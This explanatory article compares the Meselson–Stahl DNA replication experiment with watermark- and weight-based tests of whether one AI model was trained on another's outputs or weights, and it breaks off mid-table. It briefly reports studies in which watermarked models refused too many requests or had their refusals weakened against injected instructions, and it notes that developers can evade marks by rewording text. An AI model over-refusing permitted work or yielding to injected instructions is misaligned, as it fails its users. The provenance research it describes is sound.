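# Density labelling for AI models: can a Meselson–Stahl style test show that one model was trained on another's outputs or weights?

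## What did Meselson and Stahl do, and what would the same test ask of an AI model?

In *The Replication of DNA in Escherichia coli*, Meselson and Stahl (1958) showed how bacteria copy their DNA. They grew bacteria on a heavy form of nitrogen until practically all the DNA in the culture was heavy, then switched the culture to ordinary nitrogen and measured the density of the DNA as the cells went on dividing. Because old material was heavy and new material was light, the density of a molecule showed how much of it came from the parent. This technique is called density labelling.

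A language model can also descend from another. A developer can build it from an existing model's weights or train it on text that an existing model wrote, and from outside the result may look like independent work. Researchers know how to plant detectable marks in a model's text and weights, and a mark that passes from one model to the next could in principle serve as a label, as heavy nitrogen did in DNA. Nobody appears to have published an audit procedure under the Meselson–Stahl name, and the evidence on whether the analogy holds comes from research on watermarks, fingerprints and model provenance.

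### Three ways to copy a double helix

A DNA molecule consists of two long chains wound around each other. Each chain carries a sequence made up of four kinds of chemical base. Adenine pairs with thymine and guanine with cytosine, so the sequence of one chain determines the sequence of the other. James Watson and Francis Crick proposed this structure in 1953 and suggested that the molecule might copy itself by separating its two chains, with each serving as the template for a new partner. Under this semiconservative hypothesis, every daughter molecule has one old chain and one new one.

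It had no experimental support at first, and some prominent scientists doubted it. Meselson and Stahl (2019), in *How DNA Replicates*, recall that the main worry was how the chains would unwind. Max Delbrück, a physicist turned biologist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), pointed out that the two daughters would be wound round each other as many times as the parental chains had been. He dismissed both pulling them apart lengthwise and untwisting them as "too inelegant to be efficient". In 1954 he proposed instead that the chains break at every half-turn and rejoin, so that old and new sections alternate along each chain. Biologists later named this the dispersive hypothesis. On the conservative hypothesis, the original helix stays intact and serves as the template for an entirely new one. That removed the unwinding problem, but no one had worked out a mechanism, and it was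 unclear how the copying machinery could read bases buried in the core of the helix.

If all the DNA starts heavy and all new material is light, each hypothesis predicts a different set of bands when a centrifuge sorts the molecules by density.

| Hypothesis | What becomes of the parental DNA | After one generation | After two generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | The two old chains stay together | Two bands: half the DNA heavy, half light | Two bands: a quarter heavy, three quarters light |
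| Semiconservative | The two old chains part, and each takes a new partner | One band, midway between heavy and light | Two bands: half the DNA midway, half light |
| Dispersive | Pieces of old chain scatter through every chain | One band, midway between heavy and light | One band, a quarter of the way from light to heavy |

The average is the same in every row. The amount of old nitrogen stays fixed while the amount of DNA doubles each generation, so after n generations the heavy share of the total is 1/2ⁿ under all three hypotheses. Measuring only this average could not have distinguished them, because they differ in how the old material is spread over individual molecules. Under the conservative hypothesis, 1/2ⁿ of the molecules stay fully heavy. Under the semiconservative hypothesis, 2/2ⁿ of the molecules are half heavy. Under the dispersive hypothesis, 1/2ⁿ of the material in every molecule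 is heavy. One generation is enough to separate the conservative hypothesis from the other two, but telling those two apart by their bands takes two generations.

### The experiment, step by step

Meselson and Stahl took about two years to find a workable label. They first tried to make the DNA of a bacteriophage, a virus that infects bacteria, heavy with 5-bromouracil, a compound that can replace thymine and carries a heavy bromine atom. This failed for a reason they did not appreciate at the time. Phage DNA molecules exchange pieces as they multiply, joining old stretches to new ones, so no clear-cut distribution of the old material would have survived after several generations. The compound also causes mutations. So they switched to the bacterium *Escherichia coli* and to nitrogen-15, a stable isotope slightly heavier than the common nitrogen-14. Nitrogen-15 becomes part of the DNA without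 harming the cells or slowing their growth.

In the successful version of their experiment, Meselson and Stahl grew the bacteria for 14 generations with ammonium chloride of 96.5 per cent isotopic purity as the only nitrogen source. Fourteen doublings multiply a population about 16,000-fold, so light DNA from the first cells became a tiny fraction of the total.

The switch had to be abrupt, because a slow change would have produced new DNA of many densities. Meselson and Stahl left the heavy nitrogen in the growing culture and swamped it with a tenfold excess of ordinary ammonium chloride, along with some ready-made building blocks of nucleic acid. They later added more light medium to keep the culture from becoming crowded. The cells doubled roughly every 50 minutes. They took samples of about four billion bacteria just before the switch and at intervals over about four generations afterwards,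 chilled them and broke the cells open with detergent.

Meselson and Stahl put each sample in a solution of caesium chloride, a dense salt, and spun it for 20 hours at 44,770 revolutions per minute, which produced 140,000 times the force of gravity. This force drives the salt outward while diffusion carries it back, and the balance between them creates a smooth density gradient. DNA sinks where the solution is less dense than the DNA and rises where it is denser, so the DNA collects in a narrow band where the densities match, near 1.71 grams per cubic centimetre. Meselson and Stahl photographed the bands in ultraviolet light, which DNA absorbs, and used a scanner to turn each photograph into a curve whose height was proportional to the amount of DNA.

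A mixture of fully heavy and fully light DNA gave two distinct bands that differed in density by 0.014 grams per cubic centimetre, less than one per cent of the DNA's density. Density rises evenly between these bands, so the position of any other band relative to them gives the fraction of heavy nitrogen in its DNA. Meselson and Stahl estimated the error at about 2 per cent.

During the first generation, a half-labelled band grew while the heavy band faded. After one generation, all the DNA was half-labelled, which ruled out the conservative hypothesis. A light band then appeared and grew, and at two generations there were equal amounts of half-labelled and unlabelled DNA, as in the semiconservative row of the table. The half-labelled band stayed in place throughout. Under the dispersive hypothesis, it would have moved toward the light end. To check that this DNA was exactly half-labelled,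 Meselson and Stahl mixed a sample from before the switch with one taken 1.9 generations after it, so that all three bands appeared in one photograph. The middle band was centred at 50 ± 2 per cent of the distance between the outer two.

An earlier run had misleadingly shown heavy, half-labelled and light DNA side by side. Meselson and Stahl explain that Meselson, working alone, had mixed up his tubes and combined a sample from before the first doubling with one from after it. In a sound run the three kinds never occur together, because fully light DNA arises only when a half-labelled molecule is copied, and by then every heavy molecule has already been copied once. Meselson and Stahl observed in a footnote that the absence of a triple band means all the DNA molecules in the population take very nearly the same time from one copying to the next.

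### Heat, and the word "subunit"

A molecule at the midway density could have one heavy half and one light half, or it could have heavy and light material finely mixed throughout. To find out which, Meselson and Stahl took DNA from cells one generation after the switch, heated it to 100 °C for 30 minutes and spun it again. Two new bands replaced the half-labelled band. They were equal in amount and 0.015 grams per cubic centimetre apart, close to the spacing that the label alone produces. Lighter molecules form wider bands, and the widths indicated that the molecules in each new band had about half the weight of the original molecules.

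Heating raised the density of the bacterial DNA by 0.016 grams per cubic centimetre, slightly more than the full effect of the label, so unheated DNA could not serve as the reference. Meselson and Stahl instead compared the heated half-labelled DNA with a mixture of heavy and light DNA that had each been heated in the same way. The two curves were very similar, which showed that the half-labelled molecule had split into a heavy part and a light part. This ruled out Delbrück's scheme, which predicted that both parts would be mosaics. The second-generation bands were already evidence against the scheme, but the heating test is more direct because it examines the molecule's parts separately.

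They were more guarded about what the two parts were. Their first conclusion was that the nitrogen of a DNA molecule is divided equally between two "subunits", which stay intact through many generations. The results agreed exactly with what Watson and Crick had predicted, but Meselson and Stahl said they had not shown that the subunits were single chains. They were cautious because salmon sperm DNA behaved differently from bacterial DNA when heated. The chemist Paul Doty had reported that salmon DNA collapses without losing molecular weight, and they found the same in their own centrifuge. If salmon DNA was an ordinary double helix and did not separate when heated, then bacterial DNA, which did, might be something more complicated, perhaps with four strands.

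Davis (2004), in *Meselson and Stahl*, reports that Doty's conclusion later proved wrong, because his instruments were not sensitive enough to detect the change in weight. Meselson told her he wished they had had the courage to contradict an established scientist. That seems a harsh judgement, since their own measurements on salmon DNA had also supported Doty's conclusion. Stahl attributed the clean data partly to luck, because pipetting had broken the long bacterial DNA into short fragments without their realising it. An unbroken chromosome caught midway through copying would have contained both copied and uncopied stretches, and would not have given such tidy bands.

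### Weights, fine-tuning and distillation

The AI models discussed here are large language models, the programs behind chatbots. They write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. The same prompt can therefore produce many different texts, all typical of the model.

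The numbers that determine these probabilities are the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as the strengths of the connections between the "neurons" of an artificial network. Training sets the weights. An algorithm runs the model on many examples and adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The first and largest stage, pre-training, uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, and anyone who can start from another developer's work saves much of that.

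One way to do so is to start from existing weights. Some developers release theirs for anyone to download, and someone who downloads or steals a model can train it further on new examples, which is called fine-tuning. The new model's weights start as an exact copy of the old model's and diverge from them as training proceeds.

The other way is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model, usually a larger and more capable one. The student's developer needs only the teacher's answers, so distillation works even when the teacher's weights are secret. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by leading models. A student may have started from weights unrelated to the teacher's, in which case only text has passed between them.

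A model's lineage is the record of which models supplied it with weights or training text. The suspect model is the one whose lineage is in doubt.

### Marks, keys and p-values

A mark is a pattern that a model's owner adds on purpose to recognise the model or its output later. An output mark, or text watermark, is in the text the model writes. The software slightly favours certain tokens, which readers should not notice but which can be detected by counting those tokens over enough text. A weight mark is in the model itself, either as a pattern in the weights or as a secret response, such as a fixed reply to a nonsensical prompt that no ordinary user would type. In both cases, the owner uses a secret key to generate the mark and later test for it, and anyone without the key should not know what to look for.

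Heavy nitrogen produces a band that can be photographed, whereas detecting an output mark means counting tokens and testing whether the count is higher than chance would produce. In a simple case, the key splits the vocabulary into two equal halves afresh at every position, and the marked teacher favors tokens from one half, the green list. A model that has never been exposed to the mark should pick green tokens half the time. If an auditor collects 1,000 tokens from a suspect model and 550 are green, the excess over chance is 5 percentage points.

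The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the suspect model had no contact with the mark. If each token is an independent toss of a fair coin, the probability of k or more green tokens out of n is the sum of C(n, i)/2ⁿ for i from k to n, where C(n, i) counts the ways to choose i tokens from n. For 550 green tokens out of 1,000, the p-value is about 0.0009. At the same green rate, it is about 0.18 for 55 out of 100, which few people would consider grounds for an accusation, and less than one in a billion billion for 5,500 out of 10,000. The p-value falls because the auditor has read more text, not because the model is more strongly marked. A tiny p-value therefore doesn't by itself measure how much a student took from its teacher. An estimate of the green rate with a margin of error is more useful for that. Under the same assumptions, the 95 per cent range runs from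 about 45 to 65 per cent with 100 tokens and from about 52 to 58 per cent with 1,000.

A systematic review of 55 studies, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found that people often misread p-values, even when they have advanced statistical training. Perhaps the most common error is to read a p-value of 0.01 as a one per cent chance that the suspect model did not learn from marked text. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, explain that the calculation assumes the model did not, so its result cannot be the probability of that assumption. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 models, two of which learned from marked text, and flags every model with a p-value of 0.01 or less. About ten of the other 998 will be flagged by chance. Even if the test also flags the two that learned from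 marked text, about ten of the twelve flagged models will be false positives.

Greenland and colleagues also point out that a p-value tests every assumption behind the calculation at once, so a small one does not show which assumption failed. The suspect model may have learned from the teacher. It may instead have repeated a stock phrase full of green tokens forty times, so that the tokens were not independent, or the auditor may have tried twenty keys and reported the best result. A large p-value does not rule out learning from the teacher. It means that the data would not be unusual for a model that had no contact with the mark, but they may be just as unsurprising for a model that picked up a little of it.

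### The audit question

An auditor comparing a suspect model with a possible ancestor needs to find out whether the developer built the suspect model from the other's weights, trained it on the other's outputs, did both, or did neither. A developer could realistically do both by fine-tuning a model on that model's own answers. The weights and the training outputs can also come from different models, as when someone downloads one company's model and fine-tunes it on the answers of another's. An auditor who tests for only one of these ancestors will miss the other. Similarly, a finding of "neither" rules out descent only from the ancestor tested.

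In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling its Claude models, based on account and network records rather than any test of the finished models. A test of the finished model would have to rely on traces that a mark had left in it. Meselson and Stahl could also tell from their bands how much old material each molecule contained and how that material passed down the generations. An auditor would similarly want to know how much of a model came from its ancestor, and whether it came directly or through other models.

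## Which parts of the experiment's logic carry over to AI models?

Meselson and Stahl's result was hard to dispute because several conditions held together. The label was present throughout the parent DNA, did not harm the cells, and was withdrawn at a known time. Bands of known composition calibrated the measurements, and the rival hypotheses predicted different bands. The DNA's subunits were passed on intact, and nobody was trying to hide the outcome. Language models meet some of these conditions but not others. This comparison is an analysis rather than an established protocol.

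### The label and the switch

An owner can mark a model's text nearly as thoroughly as heavy nitrogen labelled the bacteria's DNA, because the software that picks each token can apply the mark whenever the model generates text. The mark is missing where only one token makes sense, as in the middle of a name or a line of code. A mark in the weights can cover much less of the model. If it consists of one secret response to one odd prompt, most of the model is unlabelled, and someone who copies a few layers may take only unlabelled ones.

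It is harder to ensure that a label is harmless. Bromouracil, the label that Meselson and Stahl abandoned, caused mutations. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) includes harmlessness in its definition of a usable mark. The mark may not lower the student's or the teacher's accuracy by more than some small number ε. The definition also requires that the test detect the mark in a student trained on marked text with probability at least 1 − ε, and that the probability of a false alarm on a clean student be at most ε.

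The label seems to do students little harm, but it can change a teacher's behaviour. In *TextSeal* (2026), students trained on a teacher's marked solutions to school mathematics problems improved about as much as students trained on unmarked ones. Verma, Phan and Trivedi's *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* tested two marking schemes on several models. Some models became more helpful but less safe, and others refused too many requests. Generating two to four marked answers and keeping the one that a separate scoring model rated highest largely undid the damage. *The Provenance Tax*, by the security vendor Lasso Security, tested another text watermark, SynthID-Text, on six models. It reports that the mark changed how correctly the models used software tools and weakened their refusals when an attacker slipped instructions into their input. Mutations could have spoiled the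 DNA experiment, but side effects like these would not spoil a lineage test, because the auditor is not studying the teacher's behaviour. They do give the owner a reason to weaken the mark or leave it off.

The switch date carries over only in part. Bergmann (2026), in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know*, reports Anthropic's announcement in August that "future Claude models will generate text that contains a watermark". The release of the first marked model will give a public date. But the label starts on that date, whereas in the experiment it stopped, and the date applies to the teacher's text, not the student's training. A developer who saved answers from an older, unmarked model can train on them years later, and the student will show no trace of the watermark. In principle, an owner could change the watermark key at intervals, so that any key that left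 a trace in a student would date the text the student learned from.

### Reference bands, and an interested party

Meselson and Stahl read their bands against two references, fully heavy and fully light DNA. For an output mark, the lower reference would normally be the rate of green tokens expected by chance, but that rate is too low for WaterMax, a scheme described in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025). WaterMax generates several natural texts and keeps one that happens to score well, rather than pushing individual tokens toward green. The usual test feeds marked text to the suspect model and checks whether the model's guess at each next token is green. A model that has had no contact with the teacher but writes much like it will often guess the natural token, which selection has made green more often than chance, so the model will look labelled.

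There is no ready-made upper reference, because the green rate of a student trained entirely on marked text varies with the strength of the mark, the student model and the training. An auditor would have to make the reference by training models on known proportions of marked text. Few auditors could afford to do this at the scale of a leading system, so most would have to calibrate on smaller models and extrapolate.

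This also makes the rival hypotheses' predictions less precise. The semiconservative hypothesis predicted that the first-generation band would lie exactly halfway between the references, and a band elsewhere would have refuted it. The hypothesis that a model was trained on the teacher's outputs predicts only a reading above chance, which many training histories could produce.

Unlike the bacteria in Meselson and Stahl's experiment, a developer who has broken a supplier's terms has a motive to defeat the test. The developer can weaken the mark by rewording the text before training on it or by training the finished model further.

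### One object, one score

Each centrifuge run in Meselson and Stahl's experiment sorted the DNA of roughly 80 million cells by density, judging by the volumes they reported, and the bands showed how the label was distributed across those molecules. The test for an output mark examines a single suspect model and gives one number for it, so it shows no such distribution.

That number is an average, and averages could not separate the three hypotheses about DNA. Suppose a suspect model picks green tokens 55 per cent of the time. It may have learned from a little heavily marked text, from a lot of lightly marked text, or from an intermediate model that was itself a student of the marked teacher. Reading more tokens would not help to choose between these explanations.

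An auditor can recover some of the relationships between models by comparing several of them, but the evidence is graded resemblance rather than distinct bands. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) compared the outputs of models in known chains of descent. Similarity was higher between parent and child than between grandparent and grandchild, and related pairs remained distinguishable from unrelated ones over those two generations. *LLM DNA* (2025) summarised the behaviour of 305 models as vectors and arranged them in an evolutionary tree. A distant descendant of a model can resemble it about as much as a loosely similar but unrelated model does, whereas a half-labelled DNA molecule stayed half-labelled however many generations had passed.

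### Scattered influence and copied weights

The other deep difference is that a DNA molecule passes one intact strand to each daughter, while a student model trained on outputs receives no piece of its teacher. Each training example slightly changes many of the student's weights, and later examples change the same weights again, so no distinct part of the finished student comes from the teacher. This resembles the dispersive hypothesis, in which pieces of the old chains are scattered through the daughter molecules.

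Density labelling has trouble detecting short, scattered stretches of new material, even in DNA. In *Unbalanced Growth, the DNA Replication Cycle and Discovery of Repair Replication*, Hanawalt (2023) recalls using it at Stanford in the early 1960s on bacteria that he and David Pettijohn had damaged with ultraviolet light. Much of the new DNA lay in stretches too short to appreciably change the density of the fragments containing them, and breaking up the fragments did not separate the new DNA from the old. The two had found repair patches embedded in the parental DNA. A small amount of teacher text spread through a student's training data could be just as hard to detect.

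Research on image generators is less encouraging. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) describes "attribution decay": in models trained on large datasets, a generated picture often can't be connected to particular training works. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) shows an example from a model trained on works by 744 artists, with versions of one picture as it would have looked if each artist in turn had been left out. An auditor of lineage has an easier task for two reasons. First, the auditor needs to know whether a whole body of text influenced a whole model, not which work influenced one output. Second, a planted mark pushes every marked example toward the same secret preference, so many tiny effects can add up, whereas the effects of unrelated works would not.

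Copied weights are much closer to a conserved subunit. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, tested whether an auditor can recognise them with no planted mark. Most language models are stacks of blocks, each of which adds a correction to the numbers passing through it. Thakur and Khoury multiply together the weight matrices within a block to get a square matrix M with d rows, then split it:

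M = (tr(M)/d) · I + E

Here tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries, I is the identity matrix and E is the remainder. Training tends to make the first term large in any model of this type, so that term is not evidence that two models are related. E differs between independently trained models. The lineage score is the cosine similarity between the two models' remainders, averaged over matched blocks. It is near 1 for closely related models and near 0 for unrelated ones.

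On small language models of about 30 million weights, the score perfectly separated 21 pairs in which one model had inherited the other's weights from 24 pairs in which it had not. Distilled students scored near zero, which is correct for a test of copied weights but means the test cannot detect distillation. The score has unusually good reference points, because a model compared with itself scores exactly 1 and independently trained models supply the lower end. With n independently trained models for calibration, the p-value can be no smaller than 1/(n + 1), so an auditor needs at least 19 of them to reach 0.05. The score is symmetric and cannot distinguish a parent from a child or from a sibling. In the DNA experiment, the direction of inheritance was known because only the parents had grown on heavy nitrogen.

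A model can also literally have several parents, since developers sometimes merge models by blending their weights. *modelDNA* (2026) estimates the proportions of such a merge from samples of the weights. For one merge with published proportions, its estimates were within 0.011 of the true values. For another, it recovered the blend's variation from layer to layer almost exactly (a correlation of 0.999). This is the nearest equivalent to reading a half-labelled band, but it requires access to the weights and a list of candidates that includes the true parents.

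### Two labels and five histories

Weights and text reach a new model by different routes, so an owner could label each separately. The owner would add a weight mark to the teacher before anyone could copy it, and set the sampling software to add an output mark with a different key.

Someone who copies a model's weights also copies the weight mark, but not the sampling software that adds the output mark. Verma and colleagues describe this kind of output mark as modifying token probabilities at inference time. It isn't stored in the weights, so the copy writes unmarked text when it runs on other software. If someone instead trains a new student model on the teacher's text, the output mark may pass to the student, but the weight mark doesn't, provided that its secret response never appears in the training text. *Watermark Basins* (2026) makes a related distinction between the models that conventional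 weight marks are designed for, which the owner marked directly, and a distilled suspect, which the owner never trained.

If both marks behave as intended, five histories should produce these readings.

| History of the suspect model | Weight mark | Output mark |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Absent | At chance |
| Fine-tuned from copied weights | Present | At chance |
| Trained on outputs, starting from unrelated weights | Absent | Above chance |
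| Fine-tuned from copied weights and trained on outputs | Present | Above chance |
| Derived from the teacher, but marks lost | Absent | At chance |

These are predictions, not measurements. Two yes-or-no readings have only four combinations, so at least two of the five histories must look the same, and here the last row is identical to the first. Partial losses cause less confusion. For example, a model that descends from the teacher by both routes but has lost its weight mark looks like one that learned only from text. Every loss makes a suspect model look less closely related than it is, so a missing mark is weaker evidence than a mark that is present. When the weights are open, a comparison like Thakur and Khoury's might still detect copied weights after the planted mark has gone, but it can't do the same for training on the teacher's text.

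The table also covers only one possible ancestor. A model fine-tuned from company A's weights on company B's answers should show A's weight mark and B's output mark, so each candidate needs its own pair of keys. The second row can fail if the owner trained the teacher on earlier marked text, because the teacher's weights may have absorbed a preference for green tokens that a copy would inherit. Some training histories fall outside the table. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), the student was trained only on the teacher's scores for the student's answers, not on the teacher's text. A mark planted in those scores appeared in the form of the student's answers and in its problem-solving strategies, where a count of green tokens could easily miss it.

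### Radioactive data

According to *Watermark Basins*, the idea of following data through a trained model comes from work on image classifiers. In *Radioactive data*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020) wanted to detect whether someone had trained a classifier on a particular collection of pictures. A classifier converts each picture into a list of numbers, its features, and compares them with a learned vector for each class, such as "cat" or "lorry". Sablayrolles and colleagues picked a random direction for each class and altered the pixels of that class's pictures so that their features shifted slightly in that direction. The changes were invisible, and every picture kept its correct label.

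The new mark always accompanied its class, so it helped the network classify images. An ordinary image watermark would not have worked, because a network learns to ignore details that do not help it classify. Similarly, cells had to take in the heavy nitrogen because they cannot make DNA without nitrogen.

To test a network, Sablayrolles and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each class's secret direction and the vector that the network had learned for that class. In a network trained only on unmarked pictures, the two are unrelated, so their similarity averages zero, with variance 1/d for d features, which gives an exact p-value. They combined the p-values of all 1,000 classes into one. A network trained from scratch has its features arranged differently from those of the network used to make the marks, so they first used unmarked pictures to fit a linear map between the two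 sets of features.

With 1 per cent of about 1.28 million training pictures marked, the reported p-value was about 10⁻⁴, and accuracy changed by no more than 0.1 percentage points. Two standard networks trained without marked data gave non-significant p-values of 0.15 and 0.51. The result also depended on the network's design. With 10 per cent of the pictures marked, the p-value was about 10⁻³³ for VGG-16 and about 10⁻¹³⁸ for DenseNet-121. An auditor who calibrated the test on one of these networks and applied it to the other would badly misjudge the share of marked pictures.

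Detection also depended on access to the weights. Without them, Sablayrolles and colleagues checked whether the network made smaller errors on marked pictures than on unmarked ones, which worked only when about 20 per cent or more of the training data was marked. They could detect smaller fractions by training a second network to imitate the first and examining the second network's weights, but this required the first network's full output probabilities. With 2 per cent of the original data marked, the p-value in the second network was just under 10⁻³, and with 10 per cent it was about 10⁻³⁴. The mark had therefore survived a round of distillation, the step that matters most for lineage.

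The method was presented as a proof of concept for developers who train in the ordinary way. Anyone looking for the secret direction could probably find it by analysing the features. *Data Isotopes for Data Provenance in DNNs* (2022) later adapted the idea for individuals, who add a faint visual pattern to some of their photographs and then look for its effect using only a model's outputs. The adapted method could tell hundreds of these patterns apart.

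### Synonyms as isotopes

*Evidencing Unauthorized Training Data from AI Generated Content using Information Isotopes* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that works without a planted label. Its "information isotopes" are different wordings that mean the same thing in a given context, much as isotopes of an element share its chemistry. The test shows a model a passage with one expression removed and asks it to pick the original from a set of near-synonyms. A model trained on the passage should choose the original more often than one that was not.

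The test covered six commercial systems and 600 news articles. Half the articles dated from 2022 and appeared in Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages widely used for training. The rest dated from 2024, after the release of the versions tested. The systems recovered the original noun 76.1 per cent of the time in the older articles and 54.5 per cent in the newer ones. With GPT-3.5, the method classified single paragraphs correctly only about 68 per cent of the time. With about 40 entries, or 10,000 words, accuracy exceeded 99 per cent. Asking the systems to continue an article and comparing the result with the original did little better than guessing.

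Qi and colleagues could calculate how much dilution weakens the test. If the developer replaces or leaves out a fraction α of the material, the difference in recovery rates is multiplied by 1 − α. The strength of the evidence grows with the square root of the number of expressions tested, so the test needs 1/(1 − α)² times as many expressions for the same p-value. That is about 1.6 times as many if a fifth of the material is gone, four times if half is gone and 100 times if nine tenths is gone.

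One weakness of the news experiment is that the two sets of articles differ in age as well as in presumed use for training. A model might correctly guess a noun in a 2022 article because it was trained on other coverage of the same events. Qi and colleagues report that the method also worked when the two sets had matching distributions, which partly answers this concern. The underlying problem is that nobody chose the original wording at random. An auditor with a secret key can often calculate how a model that wasn't trained on the text should score, but an auditor without one has to estimate that score from text known to be absent from the model's training data.

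That difficulty would be greater if someone used the method to trace a teacher model. Qi and colleagues tested for human-written text, not for another model's answers. A teacher usually outputs the most likely word, and a capable model that was never trained on the teacher's answers would often output the same one.

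## Does a watermark in a model's text pass to a model trained on that text?

A watermark avoids the main weakness of the synonym test because it uses a secret key to make some of the teacher's word choices at random. Several groups have trained students on watermarked text, and the students pick up the watermark. Whether an auditor can detect it depends mainly on how much of the training text was watermarked, what access the auditor has, and how many preceding tokens the watermark uses.

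### The green list

Before a language model picks a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities. In 2023 John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed a watermark that changes the scores just before this conversion. At each position, the software does the following:

1. It takes the last k tokens of the text, called the window, and combines them with the secret key in a hash function. The result is a number that looks random but is always the same for the same window and key.
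2. It uses this number to start a random number generator, which selects a fraction γ of the vocabulary as the green list.
3. It adds a fixed bias δ to the score of every green token.
4. It converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token in the usual way.

A bias of 3 multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e³, or about 20. If green tokens had a combined probability of 25 per cent, the bias raises it to 87 per cent. But where the model gives one red token a probability of 99 per cent, the software still picks that token about 94 per cent of the time. The watermark is therefore stronger where several tokens are plausible.

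To test a text, the owner recomputes the green list for each window and counts the green tokens. In unmarked text, each token is green with probability γ, so the p-value is the same sum as for coin tosses, with γ in place of one half.

### Changing only the randomness

The green list distorts the model's probabilities, which can make the text worse. Scott Aaronson and Hendrik Kirchner proposed a watermark, usually called Gumbel-max, that leaves the probabilities alone and replaces only the random draw. As *TextSeal* explains, the key and the window give each candidate token v a number R_v between 0 and 1, and the software picks the token with the highest value of

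R_v^(1/p_v)

where p_v is the model's probability for that token. Suppose two candidates have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and their secret numbers are 0.5 and 0.7. The formula gives about 0.32 and 0.41, so the less likely token wins. After a different window the numbers would be different. Averaged over all possible keys, each token wins exactly as often as its probability says it should.

To detect the watermark, the owner recomputes R for every token in the text and adds up −ln(1 − R). Each term averages 1 in unmarked text. In marked text, the average is 1.5 where the model had two equally likely options and about 2.1 where it had four. It stays at 1 where the model had only one option, so those tokens add only noise.

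A watermark that leaves the probabilities intact on average over keys can still give a student something to learn, because the owner uses only one key. Under that key, the same tokens have high numbers every time a given window comes up, so the teacher's text keeps favouring them there.

The drawback is that the same prompt always produces the same answer. The TextSeal scheme restores some variety by switching at random between two keys. SynthID-Text, which Google uses in its Gemini models, instead draws several candidate tokens from the model and runs a knockout tournament between them, in which secret numbers determine the winner of each round.

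### An experiment with 100,000 instructions

Training adjusts a student's weights to make each next token in the training text more probable. If green tokens often follow a certain window in that text, the student becomes more likely to produce them after that window. The green lists of different windows are unrelated, so the student learns many separate small biases rather than the key or a general rule, and it has no such bias for windows that were absent from the text.

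Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, were the first to test whether an outsider could detect these preferences in a student whose developer had not set out to copy the mark. Their teacher was Meta's Llama-2-chat-7B. Prompted with a few examples, it wrote 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, or about 14 million tokens. They used a green-list mark with γ = 0.25, δ = 3 and a window of two tokens, which was strong enough to be detected in about 100 tokens of the teacher's text with a p-value near 10⁻⁶.

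They then mixed marked and unmarked pairs into six training sets of the same size, in which 0, 1, 5, 10, 50 and 100 per cent of the pairs were marked, and fine-tuned a copy of Llama-1-7B on each. They chose this older model as the student because its original training data differed from the teacher's. The marking had little effect on the students' average score on four standard tests, which stayed between 15.5 and 15.9 per cent.

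The ordinary watermark detector works poorly on a student's answers because most of the windows in them never occurred in the marked training text. Sander and colleagues needed ways to focus on the windows that had. Their options depended on whether the auditor could see the student's token probabilities or only its text, and on whether the teacher's owner had kept the answers that the student's developer collected. The owner may have no record of those answers if the developer used other people's accounts to hide its identity.

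With text-only access, Sander and colleagues prompted the student with instructions written by the teacher and scored a token only if its window also occurred in the teacher's marked text. An owner who recorded the teacher's answers can take these windows from them. Otherwise, the owner has to generate new marked text of a similar kind and hope it overlaps with what the student was trained on. The researchers collected about 1.5 million tokens from the student, in roughly 10,000 answers, and scored 600,000 of those tokens. In one test where 1 per cent of the training text was marked, restricting the windows lowered the p-value from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹² after 75,000 tokens.

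Open access allows a more sensitive method, called reading mode. The auditor feeds the student the teacher's marked text, instead of having it write its own, and records its top prediction for the next token at each position. If the marked text up to that point ends in "the weather is" and the student's top prediction is "nice", the auditor checks whether "nice" is on the green list for the window "weather is". This tests the student in the same contexts where the teacher's software favoured green tokens. For the main results, 225,000 predictions were enough. In both methods, the auditor has to discard repeats, including windows already in the prompt, because they can make a clean student look marked.

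| Access to the student | Owner kept the training answers | Owner has no record |
|---|---|---|
| Open | p below 10⁻³⁰ with 1 per cent marked | p below 10⁻⁵ with 5 per cent marked |
| Text-only | p below 10⁻¹⁰ with 1 per cent marked | p near 10⁻⁵ with 10 per cent marked |

The figure for text-only access without a record is the least reliable of the four. When Sander and colleagues repeated that test on ten batches of text from the student trained with 10 per cent marked data, the average p-value was about 10⁻⁵, but the weakest batch gave 0.004. They tested only one student for each marked share, so none of their averages show how much the result would vary if a developer trained the same model again. They also caution that the 5 per cent threshold is not universal, because it depends on the watermark and the training method. The unmarked data also affects the result. With 10 per cent marked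 data and open access, the average p-value was 10⁻¹⁵ when the rest came from the same teacher and 10⁻³² when people had written it. Sander and colleagues suspect that human text interferes less because it shares fewer windows with the marked text.

An owner with both open access and a good record may not need a watermark. Sander and colleagues also tried a test without one. It compares how well the student predicts the recorded answers with how well it predicts new answers from the same teacher. The test gave p-values below 10⁻⁵ when the developer had trained on more than about 2 per cent of the recorded answers, but with no record it was no better than chance. The watermark is therefore most useful when the owner doesn't know which answers the student's developer collected, which Sander and colleagues consider the most realistic case.

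Using a larger teacher made almost no difference to the test result. When all the training text was watermarked, the test gave p-values between 10⁻³¹ and 10⁻³³ from 10,000 predictions for teachers with 7, 13 and 65 billion weights.

### Why longer windows weaken the transfer

In a separate experiment, Sander and colleagues had Llama-2-7B continue the openings of Wikipedia articles, with every continuation marked, and trained Llama-1-7B on the results. They then scored 30,000 tokens of the student's text, with these average p-values:

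| Window | Green list | Gumbel-max |
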